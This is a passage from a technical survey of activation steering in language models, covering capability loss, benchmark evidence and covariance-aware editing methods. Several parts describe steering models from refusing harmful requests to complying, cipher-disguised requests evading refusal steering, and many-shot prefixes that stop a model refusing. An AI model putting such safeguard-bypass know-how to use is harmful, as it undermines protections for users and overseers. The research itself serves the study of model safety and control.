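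A model's loss on its training text should have no such linear term, because training has already minimized that loss. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves this for a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. The loss rises with α², and the coefficient is again half a variance of the logit changes. The theorem covers only the loss on text like the training data, so it is narrower than the paper's conclusion that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. After fine-tuning, a chat model no longer minimizes the loss on ordinary web text, so weak steering in some directions could lower that loss.

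### Steering within a limit on lost capability

An engineer could set a limit on lost capability and steer as strongly as the limit allows. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested this with mean-difference vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gave 56 cases.

For each case, Raj chose the layer where steering worked best. Among the steering strengths that kept losses within the limit on three multiple-choice benchmarks, Raj then chose the one with the largest effect. The benchmarks were MMLU (57 academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (how everyday situations continue). A strength passed only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the limit on every benchmark. Raj then fixed the settings and repeated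 both tests on new questions.

| Limit on lost accuracy | Cases with any steering | Cases that passed both new tests | Share of steered cases | Share of all 56 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

At the one-point limit, no steering strength was acceptable in 32 cases. Of the remaining 24 vectors, 23 still changed the behaviour on new questions, so nearly all the failures came from the capability test.

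Some of those failures may be due to sampling noise, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering corrects 2% of a model's answers and makes another 2% wrong, so its true accuracy does not change. With 1,500 questions, the confidence interval extends about one point either side of the measured change. A harmless vector would then fail the one-point limit about half the time on each benchmark, but would almost never fail the three-point limit. The jump from 37.5% to 72.7% therefore does not necessarily mean that most vectors lower accuracy by one to three points.

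Raj also tested whether three kinds of control vector would change the behaviours: random vectors of the same length as the real vector, mean differences computed after randomly swapping the positive and negative labels, and random vectors scaled to cause the same divergence as the real vector on prompts about other behaviours. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Every control changed it by an average of between −1.1 and 1.4 points in each model, so disturbing the output is not enough to steer it. However, Raj did not run the benchmarks with these controls, so the results do not show whether an equally disruptive random vector would cause the same loss of capability.

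The limits protected only the abilities that the three benchmarks test. At the three-point setting, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 10.2 points. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. A larger loss on GSM8K would still make sense, because a maths solution takes many steps and one error can ruin it. If steering adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal error to each of 100 tokens, it spoils about 10% of solutions. The same steering might hardly affect a multiple-choice answer, which takes a single token.

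### Side effects grow with efficacy

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods for making a model bring a given concept into its answers, including prompting and fine-tuning. It tested them on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using up to 500 concepts. A language model rated how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2.

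Eleven measures of side effects covered:

- fluency and relevance to the instruction;
- language understanding, knowledge, simple maths and instruction-following;
- truthfulness and two kinds of social bias;
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

Yang and colleagues divided the change in each measure by that measure's full range and averaged the results. An average loss of 0.11 could mean that every measure worsened by 11% of its range, or that two worsened by 60% and the rest stayed the same.

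For methods with an adjustable strength, average side effects generally rose as the concept became more prominent. Any steering method that expressed the concept more than prompting did also had larger average side effects. This result hardly depends on how one weights the measures. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and in over 99.8% of them no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When they put most of the weight on a few measures, the figure was still 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

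A steering method called A-PSR expressed concepts more clearly than prompting did. It adds learned vectors at every layer and adjusts their strength to the activation. A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.2 points in the smaller model and 1.3 in the larger one, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Methods that learn their vectors by training on the task generally had a better trade-off between concept expression and side effects than methods that compute them directly from activations, such as the mean difference.

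The table shows results for the smaller model with English prompts and with prompts in four other languages. All scores run from 0 to 2, and each steering method uses the strength that gave its best overall result.

| Method | Prompts | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | English | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Prompting | Other languages | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
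| A-PSR | English | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| A-PSR | Other languages | 1.34 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Mean difference | English | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference | Other languages | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

In the other languages, the mean difference expressed the concept just as well but did more than twice as much damage. This is consistent with the linear theory, because the divergence from a push depends on the token probabilities, which differ between texts. An engineer who chooses a steering strength on English prompts may therefore set it too high for prompts in other languages.

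Steering does better in some narrower comparisons. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues compared steering vectors with prompting, fine-tuning and Self-Debias as ways to reduce social bias. Steering reduced bias more than prompting did and affected MMLU scores the least of the four methods. Reducing bias may require less change to ordinary answers than inserting an unrelated concept into them, and MMLU is only one measure of capability.

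### Losing coherence

Bas and Novak (2025) report much larger losses than these in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, from personality traits to imitations of public figures, and had GPT-4.1 rate the answers from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. The steering averages cover all trials, and the experiments used strengths from 1 to 20, so the averages probably include strengths higher than an engineer would choose.

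Coherence and relevance fell steadily as steering strength rose, and approached zero at the highest strengths. The target trait first became stronger and then weaker, a reversal that a linear readout cannot produce. The trait probably weakened because a judge cannot find much personality in incoherent text.

Losses also depended on what the behaviour required. The steered model expressed personality traits slightly better than the same model did when prompted (90.8 against 87.9), but it imitated public figures much less well (51.4 against 89.1). A constant steering vector can change the tone of every sentence, but imitating Marie Curie requires different facts at different points in the text.

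One way to reduce the damage is to limit how far steering can move an activation. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates each activation within a fixed plane that contains the steering direction. If the part of the activation in that plane has length ℓ, rotating it by an angle θ moves the activation by 2ℓ sin(θ/2), which is at most 2ℓ, whereas adding a steering vector can move it any distance.

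Vu and Nguyen tested rotations through the full circle, in steps of 10 degrees, in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The plane of rotation was derived from refusal, so the models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back. Their scores on six benchmarks mostly stayed close to the unsteered scores, and some were higher. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so small gains could be due to chance.

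The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, whose scores fell on every benchmark at rotations between 160 and 280 degrees. Vu and Nguyen suggest that the rotation plane also contained other features, and that smaller models are more prone to this. These tests used a version of the method that rotates only activations pointing toward refusal. When Vu and Nguyen rotated every activation, both 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text, while the larger models stayed coherent. Limiting how far steering moves an activation is therefore not always enough, because even a small change can do harm if later layers are sensitive to its direction.

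### Quadratic, threshold or neither

The best evidence for a quadratic curve comes from measurements of text prediction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered eleven models, using the recipe for contrasting texts from Chen and colleagues' persona vectors work (2025), and measured the loss on a million tokens of web text. In every model the loss was lowest near α = 0, rose on both sides, and levelled off at high strengths. The U shape matches the predicted lack of a linear term, though it does not prove that the exponent is exactly 2.

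The levelling-off occurs because a model rescales its activations to a standard size before using them. When αv is much longer than the original activation, the rescaled vector points almost exactly along v, so the output no longer depends on the prompt and increasing α further changes almost nothing.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early study, reports MMLU accuracy for Claude 3 Sonnet steered along 29 directions from a sparse autoencoder, with strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 directions, accuracy changed little between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. This pattern could fit either a threshold or a quadratic curve. On a quadratic curve, if a strength of 20 lowered accuracy by 40 points, a strength of 5 would lower it by only 2.5, which could be hard to see in the noisy accuracy estimates. The study therefore does not establish that there is a range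 with no loss.

The measurements in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) do not show whether divergence grows quadratically, as the theory predicts. The paper reports that divergence rose almost linearly as the steering multiplier went from 5 to 20, with straight lines explaining over 93% of the variance in 8 of 10 cases. But each line used only three points, at multipliers of 5, 10 and 20, and a straight line through a perfect quadratic at those points would explain 98% of the variance. Some of the divergences also exceeded 12, thousands of times those in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, so the small-push formula would not apply to them.

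Benchmark accuracy sometimes rises at low steering strengths, as the linear term allows. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), the accuracy of a small Llama model on two reasoning benchmarks rose smoothly with steering strength, then began to fall at the highest strength tested. A linear gain minus a quadratic loss would give such a curve. Yang and colleagues provide a more direct test. Some weak pushes raised the smaller Gemma model's MMLU scores, and reversing these pushes eliminated the gains or turned them into losses. The gains therefore depended on the direction of the push, as a first-order effect should.

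In Raj's tests of free-form writing, steering toward hallucination and steering away from it both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4. A linear readout cannot rise in both directions. The score may have risen because steering in either direction damaged the model's recall of facts.

None of these studies fits competing curves to the same accurate measurements, but the evidence favours a roughly quadratic loss in text prediction at steering strengths near zero, and a mixture of linear and higher-order effects on benchmarks. An experimenter could separate linear from higher-order effects by steering in each direction and its opposite at many low strengths. Half the difference between the two scores contains the linear effect. Subtracting the unsteered score from their average leaves only the change that is the same in both directions, which excludes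 the linear effect.

### What benchmark averages hide

A benchmark average may barely change when a model loses its ability in an entire subject. If steering reduced accuracy on one of MMLU's 57 subjects from 70% to 25%, the level of random guessing, and the subjects had equal numbers of questions, the overall score would fall by only 0.8 points, which is within even Raj's strictest limit. Gains and losses can also cancel. If steering corrects 5% of a model's answers and makes another 5% wrong, the model's accuracy stays the same.

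Anthropic's study found large changes in particular behaviours at steering strengths that barely affected MMLU. Steering along a direction for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while steering along a direction about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Capability benchmarks miss such changes because they do not measure these behaviours.

A fall in the average can also be hard to interpret. A model steered toward refusal might do worse on a benchmark because it has lost knowledge or just because it is refusing to answer. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) checked this in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Steering made the model refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores for factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a benchmark question, so refusals do not explain the lower scores.

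Fluent text is only weak evidence that a model has kept its abilities. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared the coherence and accuracy of steered answers from two Llama models. The least coherent answers were right 30–35% of the time and the most coherent 70–90%. But across individual answers the correlation was only about 0.30, so coherence explained about 9% of the variation in accuracy. Perplexity has a similar weakness. In Vu and Nguyen's experiments, harmful answers from steered models had lower perplexity than the refusals they replaced, so a serious off-target effect could appear as an improvement in perplexity.

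## Trials of methods built on the theory

If the linear theory is right, an edit that accounts for covariances or protected concepts should do less damage than a simpler edit with the same effect. Researchers have built several such methods since 2024, and most do less damage than adding or projecting out a plain steering vector. But many of them also make a smaller edit or leave some texts unedited, which would reduce damage even if they didn't use covariances. The most informative baselines therefore differ from these methods only in not using covariances.

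### Weighting a push by second moments

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose COAST, which chooses the edit with the smallest perturbation cost. They scale the activation h and the steering vector v to length one, then look for the edited activation x that minimizes

(x − h)ᵀS(x − h)

among those with length one and a chosen alignment vᵀx = t. Here S = E[hhᵀ] is the second-moment matrix of activations on ordinary text, which equals the covariance matrix plus a term for the average activation. The cost is therefore close to M = Σ, under which pushes along high-variance directions do the most harm.

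COAST starts at the permitted point nearest to h. It computes the gradient of the cost, removes the parts that would change the length or the alignment, takes a step, and repeats. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this procedure reaches the minimum in the limit of infinitely small steps. If S is a multiple of the identity, the starting point is already the minimum. Spherical interpolation, or Slerp, gives the same point by rotating h straight toward v until it reaches the chosen alignment.

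For example, let v = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and t = 0.6, and let S be diagonal with entries 1, 10 and 1. Slerp gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), and its squared change from h, weighted by S, is 0.53. The best edit gives about (0.6, 0.58, 0.56) and lowers the weighted change to 0.43, because it hardly changes the second coordinate, which has the largest weight. Both edits must make the same movement along v, which contributes 0.36 to each total.

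Nguyen and colleagues offer as evidence that the cost measures real damage an experiment in which they steered Qwen2.5-14B at various strengths, using COAST and plain addition. The correlation between cost and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. However, the length of the push could explain most of this. In the toy reviews, adding αv with v = (4, 2) has a cost of 126α² if M = Σ, 20α² if M = I and 3.2α² if M = Σ⁻¹. These costs differ only by constant factors, so all three would correlate equally well with accuracy across these pushes. Testing the cost matrix itself would require comparing pushes of equal length in different directions.

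The comparison with Slerp is more informative, because both methods preserve length and reach the same alignment. The trial steered refusal behaviour, and accuracy is the average over six benchmarks of 100 questions each. All figures are percentages averaged over the full range of steering strengths.

| Model | Steering success, Slerp | Steering success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
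|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67 | 52.13 | 65.95 | 65.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68 | 54.76 | 60.10 | 60.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64 | 6.93 | 71.41 | 71.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28 | 19.48 | 71.88 | 72.17 |

COAST was up to 20 points more accurate than plain addition at the same steering success, but Slerp nearly tied with COAST, so it must have had most of that advantage too. The gain therefore comes mainly from preserving each activation's length and moving it only as far as needed to reach the chosen alignment.

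Nguyen and colleagues suggest that COAST sometimes fell behind because its steps were too large. But small steps may have kept it close to its starting point. The step size that guarantees progress depends on the direction with the most variance, so in a direction with a thousandth of that variance, each step covers at most about 0.1% of the distance to the minimum. The cost matrix may also be wrong. If harm depends mainly on the length of the push, as Sadeghi and Becker's measurements suggest, Slerp is already the best edit and weighting by second moments cannot improve on it.

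### Matching the covariances of two classes

The affine map that Singh and colleagues derived in 2024 uses covariances for a different purpose. It gives the edited class the same average and covariance as the target class, with the smallest mean squared change that achieves this. If Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the edited and target classes, the map multiplies each activation's difference from its class average by

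Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2)

and then adds the target average. With one coordinate, this matrix is just the ratio of the two standard deviations. A class with standard deviation 2 would have its differences halved to match a target with standard deviation 1. If both classes are normally distributed, the map is also the cheapest way to transport one distribution onto the other.

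Singh and colleagues compared this map with a plain shift by the mean difference, applying each only to activations that appeared to belong to the source class. In GPT-2 large, an early OpenAI model, the shift lowered the share of toxic completions from 25% to 16% and raised perplexity from 24.7 to 28.0. The map, which also matches covariances, lowered the share to 9% and raised perplexity to 30.7. It removed more toxicity than the shift did, but both edits raised perplexity by nearly 0.4 points for each percentage point of toxicity removed.

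Matching covariances had a clearer advantage over the shift in reducing gender bias. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers to predict people's professions from short biographies and measured how much the rate of correct predictions for each profession differed between men and women. With Llama-2-7B activations, this gap was 0.143 without an edit, 0.139 after the shift and 0.085 after matching covariances. Accuracy was 78.6%, 79.7% and 78.3%, respectively. The shift equalizes only the two groups' averages, so their spread can still differ.

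Another experiment with the same edits illustrates how separating correlated concepts can reduce accuracy. Singh and colleagues moved the activations of tweets in one dialect of American English toward those of another, then classified the sentiment of tweets in both. When dialect and sentiment were unrelated, accuracy fell only from 75.9% to 75.1%. When 95% of the tweets in one dialect were positive and 95% of those in the other were negative, accuracy after the edit was 63.5%. The limit on erasure predicts this pattern, although it does not strictly apply here because the edit changes only one dialect's tweets.

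### Switching one concept for another

Gaintseva and colleagues use covariances to replace one concept with another while changing activations as little as possible. They start from the fact that LEACE reduces to ordinary projection, h − (vᵀh / vᵀv)v, when h̄ = 0 and Σ = I. Subtracting twice as much reflects the activation, which turns evidence for the concept into equally strong evidence against it. They call the version of this reflection that uses the true covariance matrix LEACE-Switch.

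A reflection switches in both directions. If the label separates horses from motorcycles, the edit turns horses into motorcycles and motorcycles into horses. MidSteer, their main method, avoids this by using a separate label for each concept. Let k₁ and k₂ be the covariances of the activation with the source and target labels. MidSteer finds the smallest affine edit after which the activation's covariance with the source label is k₂. For one pair of concepts and an invertible Σ, the edit is

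h + (k₂ − k₁) × [k₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − h̄) / (k₁ᵀΣ⁻¹k₁)]

The fraction is a multiple of the Wiener estimate of the source concept. The more strongly an activation expresses that concept, the further the edit moves it from the source pattern toward the target pattern. Setting k₂ to zero gives LEACE.

Gaintseva and colleagues tested three methods of making SDXL, an image generator, produce motorcycles instead of horses. All three worked about equally well. The table shows how much each method changed images of other things, measured by the Fréchet inception distance between edited and unedited images, where lower is better.

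| Method | Uses covariances | Switches one way only | Motorcycle | Cow | Pig | Dog | Legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reflection | No | No | 212.4 | 42.7 | 18.9 | 28.6 | 24.6 |
| LEACE-Switch | Yes | No | 207.6 | 25.2 | 12.6 | 20.8 | 28.2 |
| MidSteer | Yes | Yes | 12.7 | 23.9 | 12.4 | 20.7 | 27.2 |

The first two rows show that covariances reduced the disturbance to other animals by 27–41% but slightly increased it for legislators. Switching in only one direction accounts for almost all of the improvement on motorcycles and makes little difference elsewhere.

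The language results also favour using covariances. When Gaintseva and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B from toxicity toward helpfulness at the highest strength they tested, plain reflection lowered the score for four unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10, while LEACE-Switch and MidSteer both kept it at about 8.5. Part of their advantage may come from subtracting the average activation, which plain reflection does not do. Toxicity was 0.371 without steering, 0.380 with plain reflection, 0.346 with LEACE-Switch and 0.281 with MidSteer. However, MidSteer did not increase helpfulness, the target concept.

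Using covariances did not help in every case. When the same methods switched violence to peace in SDXL at the highest strength, plain reflection and LEACE-Switch changed the images by about the same amount (distances of 122.2 and 121.6), but plain reflection removed more violence and produced far more peaceful images. MidSteer removed the most violence and changed the images the most.

Gaintseva and colleagues estimated Σ from 50,000 samples. Under the simple model of sampling noise used earlier, a discriminant estimated from that many samples would have a cosine of about 0.96 with the true one when d = 4,096, as in Llama-2-7B. Their results are therefore probably closer to what methods using covariances can achieve than results from experiments with a few hundred texts are.

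### Steering only the prompts that need it

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make a model refuse malicious prompts without changing its answers to ordinary ones. The method adds αΔh to each activation h, where Δ is a matrix. For ordinary prompts, Δh must be zero, so the rows of Δ must lie in the null space of those prompts' activations. For malicious prompts, Δh should be as close as possible to a refusal vector v, with a Tikhonov penalty on the size of Δ.

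Because the target is the same vector v for every malicious prompt, the solution reduces to

h + α(wᵀh)v, with w = (PKP + λP)⁺Pk

Here P projects onto the null space, K and k are the sums of hhᵀ and h over the malicious prompts, and ⁺ denotes a generalized inverse. The vector w is a ridge readout that gives scores near 1 for malicious prompts and 0 for ordinary ones. The second moments of ordinary activations therefore determine the strength of the steering for each prompt, but not its direction.

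The table shows the share of disguised malicious requests that each model refused, averaged over seven types of attack. It also shows a utility score, averaged over four tests on ordinary prompts. Both are percentages.

| Model | Refused, unsteered | Refused, plain vector | Refused, AlphaSteer | Utility, unsteered | Utility, plain vector | Utility, AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 100 | 91.9 | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
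| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 | 100 | 97.3 | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

Most of the gain in utility comes from selective steering, since AlphaSteer uses the same refusal vector as the baseline. But selective steering needs an accurate detector. Sheng and colleagues also tested CAST, which steers only when an activation is similar enough to those of malicious prompts. With CAST, all three models scored zero on both maths benchmarks, apparently because it misclassified the problems as malicious. Information about how ordinary activations vary probably helps AlphaSteer avoid such mistakes, although the two detectors differ in other ways.

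The null space is only approximate. Real activations vary at least slightly in every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero. If the largest of these is s, the mean squared value of wᵀh on ordinary prompts can be as high as s‖w‖². With s = 0.01 and a w of length 2, ordinary prompts could typically receive up to 20% of the full push. When malicious prompts differ less from ordinary ones in the permitted directions, w has to be longer, and more of the push reaches ordinary prompts. Raising λ shortens w, but it also weakens the push on malicious prompts.

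This bound covers only text that resembles the sample of ordinary prompts. An innocent prompt in a rare language or format could have a large component in a direction where the sample hardly varied, and the constraint would not protect it. A malicious prompt can also go unsteered if it resembles ordinary text in the permitted directions. Llama refused 63% of requests disguised with a cipher when steered with AlphaSteer, and all of them when steered with the plain vector.

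Linear estimation theory suggests a gradual alternative to the cutoff. We could choose w to minimize the average of (1 − wᵀh)² over malicious prompts plus μ times the average of (wᵀh)² over ordinary ones. This would penalize each direction in proportion to how much ordinary activations vary along it, instead of forbidding some directions and leaving the rest unrestricted.

### Protecting a list of concepts

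In image generators, engineers can name the concepts they want to protect and edit the weights that process text. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), an earlier method, changes a weight matrix W₀ so that a target embedding c produces roughly the output of a neutral embedding c*, while protected embeddings keep roughly their original outputs. It minimizes the sum of the squared errors. For one target, the change to W₀ is

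ΔW = W₀(c* − c)cᵀN⁻¹

where N is the sum of ccᵀ and of ppᵀ for every protected embedding p. The edit therefore moves every embedding's output along the same line, and the output for p moves cᵀN⁻¹p / cᵀN⁻¹c times as far as the output for c. This ratio is the source of the lower bound that Zhang and colleagues prove.

If c is not a weighted sum of the protected embeddings, some matrix meets every requirement exactly, so the ratio is zero. But with fewer embeddings than dimensions, N has no inverse, and the usual remedy is to add λI. This regularization causes leakage, as it does in readout vectors. With c = (1, 0) and p = (0.8, 0.6), the protected output moves 0.17 times as far as the target output at λ = 0.1 and 0.59 times at λ = 1. The ratio approaches 0.8 as λ grows.

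Zhang and colleagues propose two projections to avoid this. The first sets c* to the projection of c onto the span of some safe concepts, which keeps c* − c short and usually makes the edit smaller. The second removes from c everything that lies in the span of the protected embeddings. If c⊥ is what remains, the edit is

ΔW = W₀(c* − c)c⊥ᵀ / ‖c⊥‖²

This leaves every protected embedding's output unchanged. For a c of length one, ‖c⊥‖² is 1 − R², so the squared size of the edit again grows with the inflation factor 1/(1 − R²). In the example, it is 2.8 times what it would be without protection. If c is a weighted sum of the protected embeddings, c⊥ is zero and no such edit exists. For long lists of protected embeddings, Zhang and colleagues protect only the set's main directions, so the protected outputs change somewhat, each by at most an amount proportional to the largest singular value discarded.

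One trial compared double projection with UCE by erasing ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. On average, an image classifier recognized the erased object in 0.8% of images after double projection and 7.8% after UCE, compared with 85.9% originally. Accuracy on the other nine objects fell by 2.4 percentage points with double projection and 6.7 with UCE. Two of the ten objects, cassette players and churches, account for more than half of UCE's losses. In FLUX, a newer image generator, accuracy on the other objects fell by 0.6 points with double projection and 2.2 with UCE, and the erased objects remained recognizable in 1.0% and 23.9% of images, respectively.

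Double projection was therefore better at both erasing and preserving concepts. It uses only the embeddings of named concepts, so the improvement does not come from covariances over ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues combine an exact constraint with a choice of c* that usually shrinks the edit, and the comparison with UCE does not separate the effects of these two changes.

Protecting the embeddings exactly did not fully protect the images. Stable Diffusion adds information about each word's position to its embedding, and attention mixes the embeddings of different words, so the edited weights receive vectors outside the protected span. Zhang and colleagues avoided the positional problem in FLUX by editing the embedding layers instead, before the model adds this information.

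### Filtering out hallucinated objects

Ali, Zoabi and colleagues (2026, *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression*) applied a Wiener-type filter to vision-language models, which often describe objects that are not in an image. They used about 3,000 images, each with one truthful and one hallucinated caption, and averaged the activations over each caption. They used the covariance matrix of the truthful averages as Σₛ. For Σₙ, they subtracted the truthful average from the hallucinated one for each image, multiplied the difference by its transpose, and averaged the resulting matrices over all images.

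Instead of the full filter, Ali and colleagues use the eigenvectors of Σₙ as coordinates and apply a separate gain to each. If the truthful variance along an eigenvector is τ² and the hallucination variance is ν, the gain is

[τ² / (τ² + ν)]^q

This approximation equals the Wiener filter if q = 1 and both matrices have the same eigenvectors. It also doesn't require inverting a matrix, which helps because 3,000 pairs are fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of a typical 7-billion-parameter model.

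The experiments used values of q between 10 and 60, which produce gains far below the Wiener gain. If ν is a tenth of τ², the Wiener gain is 0.91, but q = 10 reduces it to 0.39 and q = 60 to 0.003. In the linear model, the total error along that direction would be about 0.09τ² with the Wiener gain, 0.1τ² with no edit and 0.99τ² with q = 60. Ali and colleagues justify the exponent as a way to compensate for errors in the covariances and for differences between the calibration captions and later use. The edit is also milder than these gains suggest, because it filters only what certain blocks add to the activation. Even so, the experiments test the ordering of directions by their ratio of hallucination to truthful variance, not the optimal amount of removal.

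Ali and colleagues also checked whether the truthful part and the hallucination part are uncorrelated. If they are, their covariances should add up to the covariance of the hallucinated activations. The error in this sum was about 10% for matched captions and 141% when they paired captions from different images. The paper also lists a cross-covariance of zero for both cases, which is hard to reconcile with the 141% error.

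The table compares the filter with ordinary decoding and with Nullu, which projects out the main directions that distinguish hallucinated from truthful activations. It shows the percentage of captions that mention an absent object, followed by BLEU, a measure of similarity to human captions. All three methods used beam search, which tracks several continuations at once.

| Model | Absent objects, no edit | Absent objects, Nullu | Absent objects, Wiener | BLEU, no edit | BLEU, Nullu | BLEU, Wiener |
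|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17.4 | 17.6 | 14.9 | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.151 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 21.5 | 19.1 | 16.9 | 0.160 | 0.158 | 0.157 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 19.6 | 17.1 | 15.4 | 0.154 | 0.151 | 0.142 |

The filter had the lowest hallucination rate in all three models, but its results varied by 2 to 3 points between runs, so its lead over Nullu in any one model is uncertain. BLEU fell slightly. LLaVA's average score on ten kinds of questions about images rose from 147.0 to 148.5, though it gained 10 points in counting and lost 5 in recognizing colours. A filter computed from image captions also raised Gemma3-4B's accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 24.8% to 30.1%, so the edit did not simply trade one ability for another.

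Some of the reduction in hallucinations came from mentioning fewer objects. In another test, Gemma3-4B mentioned 8.21 objects per caption without the filter, of which 8.0% were absent from the image. With the filter, it mentioned 7.11, of which 7.3% were absent. These figures imply that the filter removed about 0.14 false mentions and 0.96 true ones per caption, or seven true mentions for each false one. Removing mentions at random would have removed between eleven and twelve true ones for each false one, so the filter was only modestly selective. Nullu removed about eight true mentions for each false one.

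The best evidence that covariances contribute comes from comparing the full filter with simpler edits to MiniGPT-4. Without an edit, 23% of captions mentioned an absent object. The full filter lowered the rate to 13%, while subtracting the mean difference lowered it only to 22% and shrinking all directions equally raised it to 24%. The covariances determine which directions the filter weakens, and the improvement must depend on those directions, since neither a constant shift nor a general weakening of the edited blocks can explain it.

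## Evidence on where the linear model fails

Most of these methods reduce damage, but they all treat the model as if it were roughly linear. That treatment rests on four assumptions.

| Assumption | What it allows | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| One covariance matrix describes all the relevant text | Computing an edit once and using it everywhere | An edit does little damage on the text used to compute Σ and much more on other text |
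| A fixed readout vector gives each concept's score | Predicting the same change in score for every text | The same push raises the score on some texts and lowers it on others |
| Pushes are small | Ignoring everything beyond the first one or two powers of α | Effects grow in proportion at first, then level off, reverse or jump |
| Later layers respond roughly linearly | Carrying a push forward with a matrix | Two weak pushes together do not have the sum of their separate effects |

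### States that no prompt can produce

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost always puts the model in states it never enters in ordinary use. This might also cause steering to fail in a more basic way.

A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited prompt length, so it can receive only finitely many prompts. Each prompt gives one activation at a given layer and token, so the possible natural activations are isolated points in a continuous space. According to the theorem, an activation steered with a mean difference coincides with another prompt's natural activation with probability zero over the model's random initial weights. The proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the weights. This function is analytic, meaning a power series describes it near every point. Unless an analytic function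 is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of probability zero, so the proof needs only one set of weights that gives a nonzero distance. An earlier theorem extends results of this kind to trained models. An engineer could choose a vector that makes the activations coincide at one token, but they would almost surely differ at the next.

Mishra and colleagues tested three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, using a refusal vector and an "evil" persona vector. Their search procedure tries every token at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it found no matching first token for any model or prompt. When they took the closest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model answered it normally.

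That procedure covers only prompts of the original length, so they also put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the test request. With 32 or more examples, a small Llama model often stopped refusing, but its activations were farther from the steered ones than they were with no examples. A long prefix changes more about an activation than refusal, so this distance does not show whether the two methods share a component along the refusal direction.

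An activation that no prompt can produce does not necessarily damage the model's output. The theorem applies even when steering moves the activation by only a millionth of its length. No prompt would produce the resulting activation, but the token probabilities would hardly change, because the output varies continuously with the activation. Damage depends on how far and in which direction the activation moves, and on how later layers respond. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close steered activations are to natural ones.

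### What a covariance matrix leaves out

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared natural activations with synthetic ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. Natural activations usually get somewhat longer as they pass through a layer, while the synthetic ones got shorter at many layers. At the best layer, this change in length alone separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997 in three models. Any quadratic penalty has the same average for both, so no such penalty fully describes what makes an activation natural. The synthetic activations gradually began to behave like natural ones in later layers, which suggests that models correct some disturbances.

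Finlayson and colleagues also found that layers compress the space around each natural activation and stretch the space between these activations. Steering should therefore have little effect until it pushes an activation across a boundary, and a large effect just beyond it. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals and compliant answers occupied separate regions, and moving a single token's activation into the refusal region made the model refuse a harmless request.

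These experiments rotated activations by up to 180 degrees. Adding a perpendicular vector a tenth as long as the activation, similar to the ones Sadeghi and Becker used in Llama and Qwen, rotates it by only about 6 degrees. Layers could respond almost linearly to rotations that small.

### Straight and curved paths

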